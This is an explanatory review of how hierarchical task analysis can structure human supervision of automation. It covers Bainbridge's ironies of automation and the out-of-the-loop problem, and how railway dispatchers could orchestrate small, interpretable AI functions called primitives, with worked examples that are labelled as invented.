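# Hierarchical task analysis as a basis for human–AI interaction in supervisory control

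## Supervisory control and how hierarchical task analysis works

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes when necessary, while the system does the detailed control. Power stations, chemical plants, aircraft and air defence systems all work this way to some degree. Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) is a method for describing such work. An analyst breaks a goal into smaller goals, identifies the actions that serve each one, and writes down the rules that set their order. Specialists in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, have used the method since the 1960s.

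When a machine takes over the control of a process, a person usually remains responsible for the outcome, but that person's work shrinks to monitoring. A supervisor who sees only the outputs of an automated system can do little more than accept or reject them. A task hierarchy might give the supervisor more control, because it divides the work into named parts that the supervisor could hand over, reorder, restrict or take back. Whether it does depends on what supervisors need to do their job and on what hierarchical task analysis produces.

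### The supervisor's job

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, traced the term "supervisory control" to the management of staff. A manager gives general directives, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the subordinates' place. In the strict sense, the computer also closes a control loop by measuring the state of the process, comparing it with a target and correcting the difference without waiting for the person. A lift operator who presses a button to stop the doors closing on a passenger is exercising a very simple form of supervisory control.

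Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's behaviour into five roles. Planning means setting subgoals and deciding what the computer should control. Teaching, which Sheridan and Hennessy call instructing, means programming those plans into the computer. Monitoring means watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments to its target values. Intervening means interrupting the automatic loop to stop a task, start a new one or deal with an emergency. Learning means using the experience to plan better next time. Monitoring and adjustment follow each other closely, but the supervisor may not apply the lessons of one run to the next plan until much later.

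A person who only monitors therefore no longer does most of a supervisor's job, including giving directions. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that a supervisory control system can never be completely closed, because the human supervisor must be able to set subgoals. They also described such systems as hierarchies in which goals pass down from the top and information about resources and limits comes up from the bottom. The reason for a decision thus lies one level above it, and the means of carrying it out one level below.

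### Levels of automation

Automation is seldom all or nothing. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, reproduced a ten-level scale from Sheridan's earlier work, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of possible actions.
3. The computer narrows the set to a few.
4. The computer suggests one action.
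5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer acts alone and takes no account of the person.

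*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function can have its own level of automation, because a single level for the whole system cannot show which part of the work the machine has taken over. In a chemical plant, for instance, an alarm system might gather and sort thousands of readings with no human help, while an operator still decides what the alarms mean and turns the valve.

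The distinction matters because a fault in one function can pass into the next. Hawley and colleagues, writing for the US Army, described how the Patriot air defence system shot down Iraqi ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in a fully automatic mode that operators only monitored. Patriot units also fired on friendly forces more often than the Army could accept, which Hawley and colleagues attributed to misclassified radar tracks. Misclassification is an error of analysis, and it becomes more dangerous when there are fewer checks between the analysis and the launch of a missile.

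### Bainbridge's ironies and the out-of-the-loop problem

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that better automation can make the human operator more important. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks are an arbitrary collection with little designed support, and in most plants they include monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

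Taking over control requires skills that monitoring does not maintain. Bainbridge cited studies of operators moving a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators brought the output smoothly to its new value in a few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so a former expert who now only monitors may perform like a novice when taking over, which usually happens because something is already wrong. The monitoring operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm cannot prepare this way.

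Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm system can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when it fails. Making operators keep a log is a weak safeguard, because people can copy figures without taking them in. Bainbridge thought another monitoring problem was more serious. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check it. The person cannot repeat the computation in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. It is unclear how useful that judgement is as a check if human judgement was too poor to make the decision.

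Training helps, but Bainbridge pointed out that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their operators almost never get to practise. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats the underlying point four decades later, that unskilled monitors would not know what to look for. Two of Bainbridge's other recommendations bear on task hierarchies. If operators must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them using methods and at a speed that the operators can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. Operators must also know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or they will have the same problems as a human team that hasn't settled who is responsible for what.

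Later researchers called the result the out-of-the-loop problem. People who only monitor automation lose skill and situation awareness, the ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next, which makes it hard for them to take over. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied a navigation task that people did with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. When the expert system failed, slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness was a shift from active to passive processing of information. The loss depended heavily on how much control the person kept.

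Which part of the task the person keeps also matters. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested 30 people in a simulation at various levels of automation and made the automation fail several times. Automating the execution of the task improved performance most while the automation worked, but people recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been executing the task for them. Automating the choice between options lowered workload and raised situation awareness but improved performance only slightly.

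These tasks were simplified, and the trade-off may be weaker in real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with expert operators in a full-scope simulator and reported data against it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that features of the simulation and the measures limited the conclusions those data could support. The size of the trade-off among experts is therefore still disputed, but Bainbridge's argument about unpractised skills does not depend on it.

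### Why process control needed a new kind of analysis

A designer needs a description of a job before deciding which parts of it a person should keep. The classical tool was time-and-motion study, which breaks repetitive manual work into movements. During the 1950s, automation reduced the physical effort of industrial work and increased the mental effort of monitoring and controlling machinery. A record of movements explains little about this mental work, such as when an operator watches a panel for an hour and then makes one correct adjustment.

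Researchers at the University of Hull developed HTA in the 1960s, originally to train operators in the steel and petrochemical industries. Annett, one of those researchers, later gave a full account of the method in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (2003) and traced it to two ideas. One came from psychologists who modelled behaviour as nested feedback loops. To hammer in a nail, a person tests whether the nail is flush, hits it if it is not, and repeats this until it is. Larger tasks contain loops inside other loops.

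The other idea was statistical. If the errors of a system's components are uncorrelated, their variances add:

σ²(total) = σ²(1) + σ²(2) + σ²(3) + …

Large errors therefore contribute disproportionately to the total. Suppose two components have typical errors of 4 and 3 units, giving a total error of √(16 + 9) = 5. Halving the larger error reduces the total to about 3.6, while halving the smaller one reduces it only to about 4.3. Analysts should therefore look for the largest sources of error and focus their effort there. In Annett's account, HTA is this kind of search. It differs from mere description because its purpose is to find the causes of poor performance and propose solutions.

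### Goals, operations and plans

HTA starts from goals rather than a list of activities. In complex work, people reach the same goal in different ways depending on circumstances, so a list of actions without their purposes can mislead. Annett prefers to express a goal as an observable state of affairs, such as a tank at a certain temperature. A goal is active while someone is pursuing it and latent if it would matter only under conditions that have not arisen, as with most emergency goals.

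The unit of analysis is the operation, which consists of a goal, the input that activates the goal, the action taken to attain it, and the feedback that shows it has been attained. Feedback is the part analysts most often neglect. Annett suggests this is because they write "do x" where they should write "achieve state x", and so assume that the action will succeed. This omission is a serious problem in process plants. Shepherd (1992), in *Training Process Control Skills*, noted that the plant may take several hours to respond to an action, so trainees have to learn to act on present cues without waiting to see the consequences.

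The analyst divides each operation into suboperations, which must not overlap and must together cover the whole operation. Annett recommends this as a logical check on the decomposition. It can also prevent two agents from doing the same work or part of the work from being left unassigned.

A plan is the rule that sets the order of suboperations. The simplest plan is a fixed sequence, in which attaining one subgoal activates the next. In a selective plan, the choice of suboperation depends on which conditions hold. A parallel plan requires people to pursue two or more goals at once, because the higher goal fails if any of them does. Each type of plan has characteristic errors. People forget steps in long, rarely practised sequences. Under selective plans, they apply the wrong rule, or the right rule to the wrong object. Parallel plans expose them to distraction and overload.

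Numbers show where each operation sits in the hierarchy. The overall goal is 0, its suboperations are 1, 2 and 3, and the suboperations of 2 are 2.1, 2.2 and so on. In an analysis of supermarket checkout work that Annett reproduces, "enter price" is operation 2.5.3. The numbers follow the order of description, which need not be the order of execution. Huddlestone and Stanton (2016) explained in *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies* that an underline in a diagram conventionally marks an operation the analyst has not divided further. In plans, ">" means "then" and "+" means "in parallel with".

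Annett sets out the procedure in seven steps. The analyst first decides the purpose of the analysis, then gets designers, managers and operators to agree on the goals and on what evidence would show that people have met them. The third step is to choose sources of information, such as interviews, manuals, accident records and direct observation. Interviews alone can fail, as in one case Annett saw where even skilled operators could not identify the cues behind an important decision. Only an experiment that blocked some of the information revealed that the operator was unconsciously listening to the machinery rather than looking at the product.

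In the fourth step, the analyst drafts the hierarchy, including what might happen as well as what should. In the fifth, the analyst takes the draft back to the people who know the work and revises it until they find no more errors or omissions. The analyst then identifies the operations that matter most for the purpose of the analysis, and finally forms hypotheses about why performance fails and tests proposed remedies. Annett admits that analysts rarely report such tests, although nothing else can properly validate the analysis.

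### When to stop

An analyst could go on dividing operations indefinitely, down to the movement of a finger. The stop rule prevents this. For each operation the analyst estimates the probability of failure, p, and the cost of failure, c, and compares their product with a threshold, θ, that the organisation is willing to accept:

- if p × c ≤ θ, stop;
- if p × c > θ, divide the operation further.

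The product is the expected loss from that operation. The rule concentrates effort where failure is likely, expensive or both, and it lets branches of one hierarchy end at different depths. Its weakness is that analysts often lack the data to estimate p and c and have to guess, as Annett acknowledges. The product is also the same for a one-in-ten chance of losing £1,000 and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing £1 million, though many plant managers would not treat those risks as equal.

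Other purposes call for other stop rules. A training course for complete novices needs more detail than a study of new equipment for experienced staff, and a designer may want to stop before the description commits the design to particular hardware. R. Crawley's 1982 study of air traffic control, which Annett summarises, is an early use of the method to think about automation. Crawley stopped at tasks that controllers could readily identify and judge to be especially demanding or satisfying, and used those judgements as a basis for deciding whether to consider automating the tasks.

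Crawley's criterion considers what the work means to the person doing it, which p × c leaves out. Bainbridge gives a reason to take this seriously. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

### A worked example

In this example, a small plant makes resin in a heated, stirred vessel. The plant and its figures are invented. Operation 0 is to produce a batch that meets the specification, and its plan is the fixed sequence 1 > 2 > 3. The company will accept an expected loss of £50 per batch from any one operation, so θ = £50.

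| Operation | p per batch | c | p × c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vessel filled with the correct ingredients | 0.001 | £5,000 | £5 | Stop |
| 2. Reaction complete | 0.030 | £20,000 | £600 | Divide |
| 2.1. Contents at 80°C | 0.002 | £20,000 | £40 | Stop |
| 2.2. Temperature held at 78–82°C for two hours | 0.026 | £20,000 | £520 | Divide |
| 2.2.1. Any drift detected | 0.002 | £20,000 | £40 | Stop |
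| 2.2.2. Falling temperature corrected | 0.001 | £20,000 | £20 | Stop |
| 2.2.3. Rising temperature corrected | 0.023 | £20,000 | £460 | Cause found |
| 2.3. Contents evenly mixed throughout | 0.002 | £20,000 | £40 | Stop |
| 3. Batch in the storage tank | 0.005 | £2,000 | £10 | Stop |

Filling the vessel needs no further analysis, but the reaction does, because a failed batch costs £20,000 and about one batch in 33 fails. Plan 2 is partly parallel, because the operator heats the contents (2.1) and then holds the temperature (2.2) while mixing throughout (2.3). This is written as (2.1 > 2.2) + 2.3. Nearly all of the expected loss comes from the temperature-holding step. Its plan, Plan 2.2, is selective. The operator watches for drift (2.2.1) for two hours, and goes to 2.2.2 if the temperature is falling or to 2.2.3 if it is rising.

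At the third level, almost all of the loss comes from operation 2.2.3. Its goal is to return the temperature to 80°C, its input is a reading above 81°C and rising, and its action is to open the cooling valve. The feedback is a falling temperature, which appears only four minutes later. An operator who sees no change after one minute opens the valve further, and the batch becomes too cold. The expected loss is still above £50, but the analyst can stop here because the source of the error is clear enough to suggest a remedy, which Annett considers sufficient reason to stop.

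The result depends on the invented numbers, just as a real analysis would depend on its estimates. With a threshold of £550, the analysis would have stopped at operation 2.2, and nobody would have examined the cooling valve. A tenfold underestimate of p for operation 2.1 would have hidden an expected loss of £400.

### Dividing operations between people and machines

In HTA, an operation consists of a goal, an input, an action and feedback, and either a person or a machine can perform it. Annett remarks that the concept applies equally to a human operator and a thermostat. HTA can therefore be used to allocate work between them. *Hierarchical task analysis* (Stanton, 2006) lists allocation of function among the method's established uses, along with interface design and error prediction.

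In the resin plant, a metering pump could perform operation 1 and an alarm could perform 2.2.1. For 2.2.3, the company could install an automatic controller that allows for the four-minute delay, give the operator a display of the predicted temperature, or provide practice on a simulator. The controller might well save the most batches, but the operator would then have to check it and take over the cooling when it fails. This new task has its own input, action, feedback and probability of failure, so the analyst has to add it to the hierarchy and repeat the procedure. Otherwise it becomes one of the leftover tasks that Bainbridge described, and the operator will have to do it without recent practice.

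The hierarchy does not determine who should do what. Annett states that HTA contains neither diagnoses nor solutions, and that a model of the task needs to be combined with models of the machine's surroundings and the agent's abilities. The result also depends on the analyst's skill. The method produces a list of candidate tasks, each with a purpose, a condition for starting and a sign of completion. Designers must choose among them on other grounds, such as expected loss or the demands and satisfactions that interested Crawley. Research on railway traffic control has added a criterion close to Bainbridge's demand for methods that operators can follow. Researchers look in the dispatcher's tasks for primitives, which are automated functions narrow enough for an operator to understand their purpose and how they reach their results.

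## Railway traffic control: deriving small AI functions from the dispatcher's tasks

Trains on busy lines run close together, so one late train can delay many others. When a track closes or a train breaks down, control centre staff have to decide, often within minutes, which trains should wait, take another route or use a different platform. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, describe how a local decision can affect traffic across the whole network. Even a poor decision should not endanger anyone, because the signalling works independently of the people and software that reschedule trains. It mainly causes delays, so rescheduling is a fairly low-risk setting for trying new ways to divide work between people and AI.

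In Germany, signal setters are responsible for safe operation in small areas, while dispatchers watch longer stretches of line and coordinate the signal setters, usually by telephone. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a program that the German rail infrastructure manager is piloting to help dispatchers. ADA-PMB takes a snapshot of the trains and tracks, then searches for up to 60 seconds for the routes, speeds and train orders that minimise total delay at scheduled stops, taking account of each train's priority. It issues recommendations only if it can prove that the solution is within 10% of the best possible one. For example, it might recommend that a fast train overtake a slow one at a particular station.

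The dispatcher can accept or reject the suggestion. In the pilot it appears in a separate window, so the dispatcher has to find the trains in the main control system, judge whether the suggestion makes sense and phone the signal setter. Zieger and Richta report that some recommendations go unused as a result, especially when there are many conflicts at once. According to Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*, DB InfraGO planned to move the recommendations onto the dispatchers' main screens by December 2026 and to replace many of the phone calls with a digital workflow from 2027. These changes would save time, but the dispatcher would still only be able to accept or reject a suggestion.

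### Why explanations may not be enough

In *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026) propose replacing a single opaque controller with many primitives. The dispatcher would choose which primitives to use, set priorities and decide on a strategy, and the primitives would carry out the detailed work on their own.

The proposal comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for railways, electricity grids and air traffic control. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, set out the project's three modes of human–AI interaction:

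- **AI-assisted full human control.** AI gathers and combines information and may suggest options, but a person carries out every action.
- **Joint human–AI decision-making.** Both can observe, decide and act, so each needs to know what the other is doing.
- **Full AI-based control.** AI functions run autonomously, and the operator orchestrates them.

Primitives belong to the third mode. A person still has work to do in this mode, despite its name, and Dettling and colleagues examine what that work should be.

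Dettling and colleagues start from Bainbridge's observation that automation turns operators into monitors who remain responsible for the outcome. They give two reasons why adding explanations to the AI's output, a common remedy, may not solve this problem. People can struggle to reconstruct an AI system's reasoning even when given an explanation, and a good explanation does not change the decision they have to make. If ADA-PMB added that the overtaking manoeuvre would save six minutes, the dispatcher would be better informed but would still have to choose between "accept" and "reject". A similar limitation applies to a scheme they cite in which two independently trained systems make each decision and a person steps in when the systems disagree. The person sees fewer cases but has no more say in how either system works.

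The point about roles is stronger than the point about understanding, because it would hold however good explanations became. Dettling and colleagues support the point about understanding with work by Buçinca and colleagues, but the main finding of that work was that explanations can improve people's decision-making skills if they anticipate the person's misconceptions. Dettling and colleagues accept that explanations can help. They also assume, but do not test, that combining opaque AI with a passive role does harm. Two of the five researchers had already reached a similar conclusion about recommendation systems in *The supportive AI framework* (Wäfler, Hamouche and Eisenegger, 2025), which argues that systems that leave people to accept or reject advice often overstrain them.

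Even if the passive role is the main problem, it could be solved without primitives. Mussi and colleagues describe highly automated rescheduling systems whose supervisors adjust the priorities and delay thresholds. A dispatcher who could tell ADA-PMB to favour commuter trains for the next hour would be directing it, although the optimiser would remain a single large program. Primitives would add access to the intermediate steps, so the dispatcher could, for example, correct the list of delayed trains before any software started looking for new routes.

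### Wahde and Virgolin's readable building blocks

The idea of interpretable primitives comes from research on chatbots. In *The five Is*, Wahde and Virgolin (2021) worried that neural networks usually give good answers but occasionally fail badly, for reasons nobody can trace. They proposed building the decision-making part of a conversational system from components whose purpose and workings are both easy to understand, such as "find", "sort" and "compare". In their proposal, neural networks could still help interpret a user's question or vary the wording of an answer, but would play no part in the decision.

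As an example, they described how a system could name the second largest city in France:

1. Find all the cities in France.
2. Sort them by population in ascending order.
3. Take the second city on the list.
4. Extract its name.

These steps would return the second *smallest* city, because the list should be in descending order. Anyone who reads the steps carefully can find the mistake and correct it by changing one word, which would be impossible with a network of several billion parameters. But the same mistake occurs in the paper's program code, its sample explanation to a user and its sample dialogue for teaching the system. Someone still has to look for such errors, and a dispatcher has little time to do so during a disruption.

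Wahde and Virgolin (2022) went on to build such a system, DAISY. It stores facts separately from procedures, which consist of small "cognitive actions" much like the four steps above. Each action includes its own description, so DAISY can list exactly what it did to reach an answer. A user can teach it a new procedure in plain language, and DAISY may then suggest a generalisation, such as applying a question about France to every country in its store of facts. The user decides whether to accept the suggestion.

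Wahde and Virgolin compared DAISY with two neural networks from 2020: DF-Net, which other researchers had trained for this kind of dialogue, and GPT-3, a general-purpose language model. The tests used one public collection of questions to an in-car assistant about routes, weather and appointments, and another of visitors' questions about hotels, restaurants and sights. Wahde and Virgolin taught DAISY one request for each of these six topics and added a small neural network to match differently worded questions to the ones DAISY had learned.

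They measured precision, the share of details in the answers that were correct, and recall, the share of required details that the answers contained. They used both the original collections and reduced versions of 45 questions each, which contained only variants of the requests they had taught DAISY.

| Test questions | System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-car, original | DAISY | 92.3% | 32.1% |
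| | DF-Net | 68.3% | 57.6% |
| Visitor, original | DAISY | 86.5% | 20.5% |
| | DF-Net | 29.6% | 42.2% |
| In-car, reduced | DAISY | 100% | 81.5% |
| | GPT-3 | 85.3% | 73.3% |
| | DF-Net | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| Visitor, reduced | DAISY | 100% | 75.0% |
| | GPT-3 | 97.2% | 85.8% |
| | DF-Net | 37.3% | 41.7% |

On the original questions, the details DAISY gave were correct far more often than DF-Net's, but DAISY left out many more of the details it should have given. Its perfect precision on the reduced sets shows little because, as Wahde and Virgolin explain, DAISY could not, by construction, retrieve a wrong detail on those questions. Its low recall on the original questions is also partly a result of the set-up, because DAISY had learned only one type of request per topic, while DF-Net had trained on many examples. Wahde and Virgolin say it is unclear what a fair comparison would look like. Language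 models have also improved greatly since GPT-3, so the size of the differences is a poor guide to how DAISY would compare with a current model. It is still plausible that a narrow function is reliable on the cases its designer had in mind and of little use on others.

How much this matters depends on the task. A chatbot that cannot answer can say so, and the user can ask somebody else. But a function that lists delayed trains for a dispatcher can leave one out without any sign. Low recall may be worse than low precision for that task, because a dispatcher can quickly dismiss a train that should not be on the list but may not think of one that is missing.

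Another weakness is that a sequence of clear steps can still produce nonsense if an opaque component supplies the wrong input. When a user asked DAISY for an Indian restaurant in the north of the city, the neural network that matched questions connected the word "restaurant" to a place named Restaurant Alimentum, and DAISY described its modern European food. Every step after the matching was readable and correct. When Wahde and Virgolin required an exact match instead, DAISY replied that it did not understand. They have not studied how any of this affects users.

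### Three criteria for a good primitive

Wahde and Virgolin described what primitives should be like, but not how to find them in an existing job. Dettling and colleagues turned the description into three criteria. *Clarity of purpose* means that people can tell at once what a primitive is for. *Process transparency* means that they can follow how it produced its output without having to understand the AI mechanism inside it. *Granularity* means that it does neither so much that it becomes another black box nor so little that people need an unmanageable number of primitives.

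Each criterion has two or three indicators, which an analyst rates as low, medium or high.

| Criterion | Indicator | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of purpose | Logical link to the goal | Could just as well serve another goal | Contributes directly to this goal |
| | Defined object | Unclear what it applies to | Applies to a clearly bounded set of things |
| | Purpose clear from the label | Ambiguous even in context | Obvious in context |
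| Process transparency | Clear action type | Mixes several actions | Does one thing, such as compare or classify |
| | Inputs can be specified | Important inputs remain implicit | All necessary inputs have names |
| Granularity | Completeness | Starts or ends in the middle of a process | Has a clear start, end and result |
| | Combinability | Has unclear connections or side effects | Works easily with other units |
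| | Cognitive manageability | Likely to overload people | Easy to control, alone and in combination |

A medium rating means the unit broadly meets the indicator but leaves room for doubt. For example, an analyst might be able to name some of the key inputs but not all. To qualify as a primitive, a unit needs a high rating on all three criteria. Dettling and colleagues do not explain how to combine the indicators into a rating for each criterion, so two analysts could disagree about a unit that scores high on two indicators and medium on the third.

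The eight indicators correspond closely to the parts of an operation in HTA, except that none of them covers feedback. Clarity of purpose covers the goal, and process transparency covers the action and the input. A complete unit must produce a result, but the result may not show that the unit has achieved its goal. For example, a dispatcher given a list of delayed trains would need something else, such as a count of all the trains due on the line, to know that the list is complete. Annett found that analysts often leave feedback out of task descriptions, and a designer who relied on the indicators alone could leave it out of the software too.

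### From the dispatcher's account to a set of candidates

Researchers first interview or observe traffic controllers to find out what they do in a given situation and why. Next, they identify the overall goal, collect the tasks and subtasks that serve it, and ask the controllers what they are trying to achieve in each phase. Finally, they sort this material into goals and matching tasks.

In the second step, Dettling and colleagues arrange the goals and tasks in an HTA. They chose HTA because it divides complex work into limited units and attaches a goal to each one. A designer therefore has a purpose for every possible primitive before writing the software.

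In the third step, the analyst rates the smallest subtasks in the hierarchy against the three criteria. If a subtask does not score high on all three, the analyst rates the larger task above it, and continues upwards until a task does.

In Dettling and colleagues' railway dispatching example, "select the best rerouting strategy" is a weak candidate for a small AI function because it bundles several actions and trade-offs. A stronger candidate is to identify the trains that a disruption will affect at location X during time window Y. This function has a clear purpose and named inputs, and it can follow a simple rule, which is to include every train whose planned route crosses X during Y.

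To see how the method would work, suppose that a track closes at 14:00 and engineers expect to reopen it at 16:00. The two candidates above come from Dettling and colleagues, but the rest of this hierarchy and all the ratings and figures that follow are invented. Operation 0 is to have traffic running to a workable plan during the closure. It has four suboperations:

- 1\. Location and length of the closure known
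- 2\. Affected trains identified
  - 2.1. Planned route and times of each train looked up
  - 2.2. Trains that cross the closed track during the closure marked
- 3\. Best rerouting strategy selected
- 4\. Changes passed to the signal setters

The plan is 1 > 2 > 3 > 4, and the dispatcher returns to 2 if the engineers change their estimate. An analyst might rate three of these units as follows.

| Unit | Clarity of purpose | Process transparency | Granularity | Decision |
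|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1. Look up a train's route and times | Medium | High | Low | Move up to 2 |
| 2. Identify affected trains | High | High | High | Accept |
| 3. Select the best rerouting strategy | Medium | Low | Low | Reject |

Looking up a route is too small a task to be useful by itself, because it serves many purposes and stops in the middle of a process. Moving up one level in the task hierarchy solves this by joining the lookup to the step that uses its result. The larger unit takes a location and a time window and returns a list of trains.

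A rule can be readable and still be wrong, for example if the software compares the closure with timetabled times when some trains are running late.

| Train | Timetabled at the closed track | Current delay | Expected there | On the list? | Really affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13:50 | 15 min | 14:05 | No | Yes |
| B | 14:20 | None | 14:20 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 15:10 | 5 min | 15:15 | Yes | Yes |
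| D | 15:55 | 10 min | 16:05 | Yes | No |

The list contains B, C and D, but the closure will affect A, B and C, so precision and recall are both two-thirds. If the dispatcher notices that train A is missing, the cause is easy to find, and a developer can correct it by using expected times instead of timetabled ones. With a single program that went straight from the closure to a new timetable, the dispatcher would see only that train A had no new route and would have to guess why. But the dispatcher has to notice the missing train first. Feedback would help with this, for instance a second list of late trains that will reach the closed track soon.

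### When the search goes in the wrong direction

Searching upwards works for route look-ups because they are too small, and a larger unit can complete them. "Select the best rerouting strategy" already mixes too many actions, and the unit above it, operation 0, adds identifying trains and informing signal setters. Moving up cannot simplify a unit because a larger unit always contains everything in the smaller ones below it.

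The analyst has to go down instead and divide operation 3 further:

- 3.1. Possible diversions for each affected train listed
- 3.2. Extra delay on each diversion calculated
- 3.3. Conflicts between diverted trains found
- 3.4. Priorities between trains set
- 3.5. One plan chosen

The first three might well qualify as primitives. Each does one thing and uses inputs the analyst can name. The other two involve weighing the interests of different passengers and train companies, which is the kind of work Dettling and colleagues want people to keep. The dispatcher could run 3.1 for long-distance trains only, rule out a diversion because a freight train is due on that line, and then use 3.3 to find any remaining conflicts. If the engineers later postponed the reopening to 17:00, the dispatcher could run operation 2 again with the new time and see which trains to add. This is much closer to directing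 than accepting or rejecting a finished plan is.

Dettling and colleagues describe only the upward search, so the search works as intended only if the lowest level of the HTA is already detailed enough. The usual stop rule does not guarantee that detail, because it depends only on the expected loss, p × c. An operation's risk does not determine how simple it is, as two more invented estimates show. Suppose the railway will accept an expected loss of £500 per disruption from any one operation.

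| Operation | p | c | p × c | Stop rule | Suitable as a primitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Best rerouting strategy selected | 0.01 | £20,000 | £200 | Stop | No, it does too much |
| 4. Changes passed to the signal setters | 0.03 | £30,000 | £900 | Divide | Yes, as it stands |

Experienced dispatchers seldom choose a very bad strategy, so the stop rule does not divide operation 3, although it is far too broad for a primitive. Passing on changes by telephone is more error-prone, so the rule divides it into giving an instruction, hearing it repeated and confirming that the signal setter has acted. These steps help show where mistakes happen, but a designer would probably want one function that sends a change and reports whether the signal setter has accepted it.

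An analyst who wants to find primitives therefore needs another stop rule. The analyst could keep dividing tasks until every unit at the bottom either does one thing with named inputs or requires a judgement that should stay with a person. This fits HTA practice, in which analysts generally choose a stop rule to suit the purpose of the analysis. Railways then could not simply reuse hierarchies made for training or accident prevention.

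Searching for well-defined units could also leave the dispatcher with the kind of arbitrary collection of tasks that Bainbridge warned about, because it selects tasks that are easy to specify. In the example, the dispatcher still sets priorities and chooses the plan, which makes a reasonably coherent job. In another hierarchy, the remaining tasks might be dull or unrelated. The eight indicators would not reveal this, because they apply only to the primitives. *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, by Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues, describes a related method from the same university that also begins with a task analysis, but then assesses how each possible AI function would affect the person's role. The two methods could be used together, one to identify possible primitives and the other to reject those that would leave the dispatcher with a poor job.

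### Does the inside of a primitive have to be readable?

Researchers on the same project have different ideas of what a primitive is. Wahde and Virgolin's original definition requires people to understand both how a primitive works and what it is for. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite this work but write of "black-box primitives", in which operators ideally never need to intervene. Mussi and colleagues go further and suggest that operators may not need to understand the algorithms at all, as long as the AI acts safely. Dettling and colleagues are somewhere in between, since they want people to be able to follow the process that leads to a result, but not necessarily the AI mechanism.

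The difference would matter for a function that predicts how long a closure will last. A neural network could do this using the type of fault, the location and the time of day. It does one thing and has named inputs, so it could receive a high rating on both indicators of process transparency, even if nobody could say how it weighs the inputs. The heading of that criterion refers to the steps or rules that lead to the result, but the analyst can rate both indicators without writing down those steps or rules. Under Wahde and Virgolin's definition, the network would be acceptable only if it played no part in the decision, which is hard to ensure when its prediction determines which trains to divert.

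The looser definition can be defended because a small, well-tested black box in a visible sequence is much less of a problem than one that produces the whole plan. Dispatchers already rely on instruments that they could not explain in detail, and a bounded function is easier to test than a whole controller. One can compare predicted and actual closure times over several hundred incidents to learn how far to trust the predictions. If the function proves unreliable, the dispatcher can enter an estimate by hand and keep using the other primitives.

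But this version loses part of what made primitives attractive, because the dispatcher cannot inspect the reasoning behind a prediction that looks wrong. The dispatcher has only the prediction's track record to go on, which may not cover an unusual fault. By contrast, anyone can check the rule behind the list of affected trains in the example above by applying it to a single train. Treating both as interpretable would hide this difference. A simple solution would be to add an indicator for whether a person could reproduce the result for one case by hand, and to label the primitives that do not meet it.

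The looser definition also makes manual control more important. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that when something goes wrong, operators must be able to fall back to lower levels of automation and control the finest details. To do that, a dispatcher must know how to identify affected trains and work out diversions without help. Orchestration gives dispatchers practice in choosing and ordering functions, but not in doing those tasks themselves.

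### What a trial would need to show

Dettling and colleagues expect an active role to keep dispatchers engaged and develop their skills. They acknowledge that they had not built any primitives or tested the method when they published it. They plan to develop primitives for critical systems and evaluate them later in the project. The project runs until the end of March 2027, according to *AI4REALNET*, a project page from their university, FHNW.

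The project's other public results do not yet supply the missing evidence. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a report on the European Commission's research portal, covers the year to September 2025. It describes software agents that negotiate with each other under a human "director", and an evaluation plan with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, but it does not report any tests of primitives. The project publications listed on CORDIS include work on job design and on learning algorithms for power grids, but no trial in which dispatchers orchestrate small functions.

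In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, people recovered less well from failures of automation that carried out tasks for them, as primitives would, which gives some reason for caution. The dispatcher would be more involved than people were in that experiment's most automated conditions, which might reduce the effect, but nobody has measured this. Dettling and colleagues plan to evaluate system performance and human acceptance. Neither would show whether dispatchers understand the situation better or can take over when a primitive breaks down, which are the problems that led to the proposal. A useful trial would make a primitive fail without warning and compare the dispatchers' recovery with that of dispatchers using a system like ADA-PMB.

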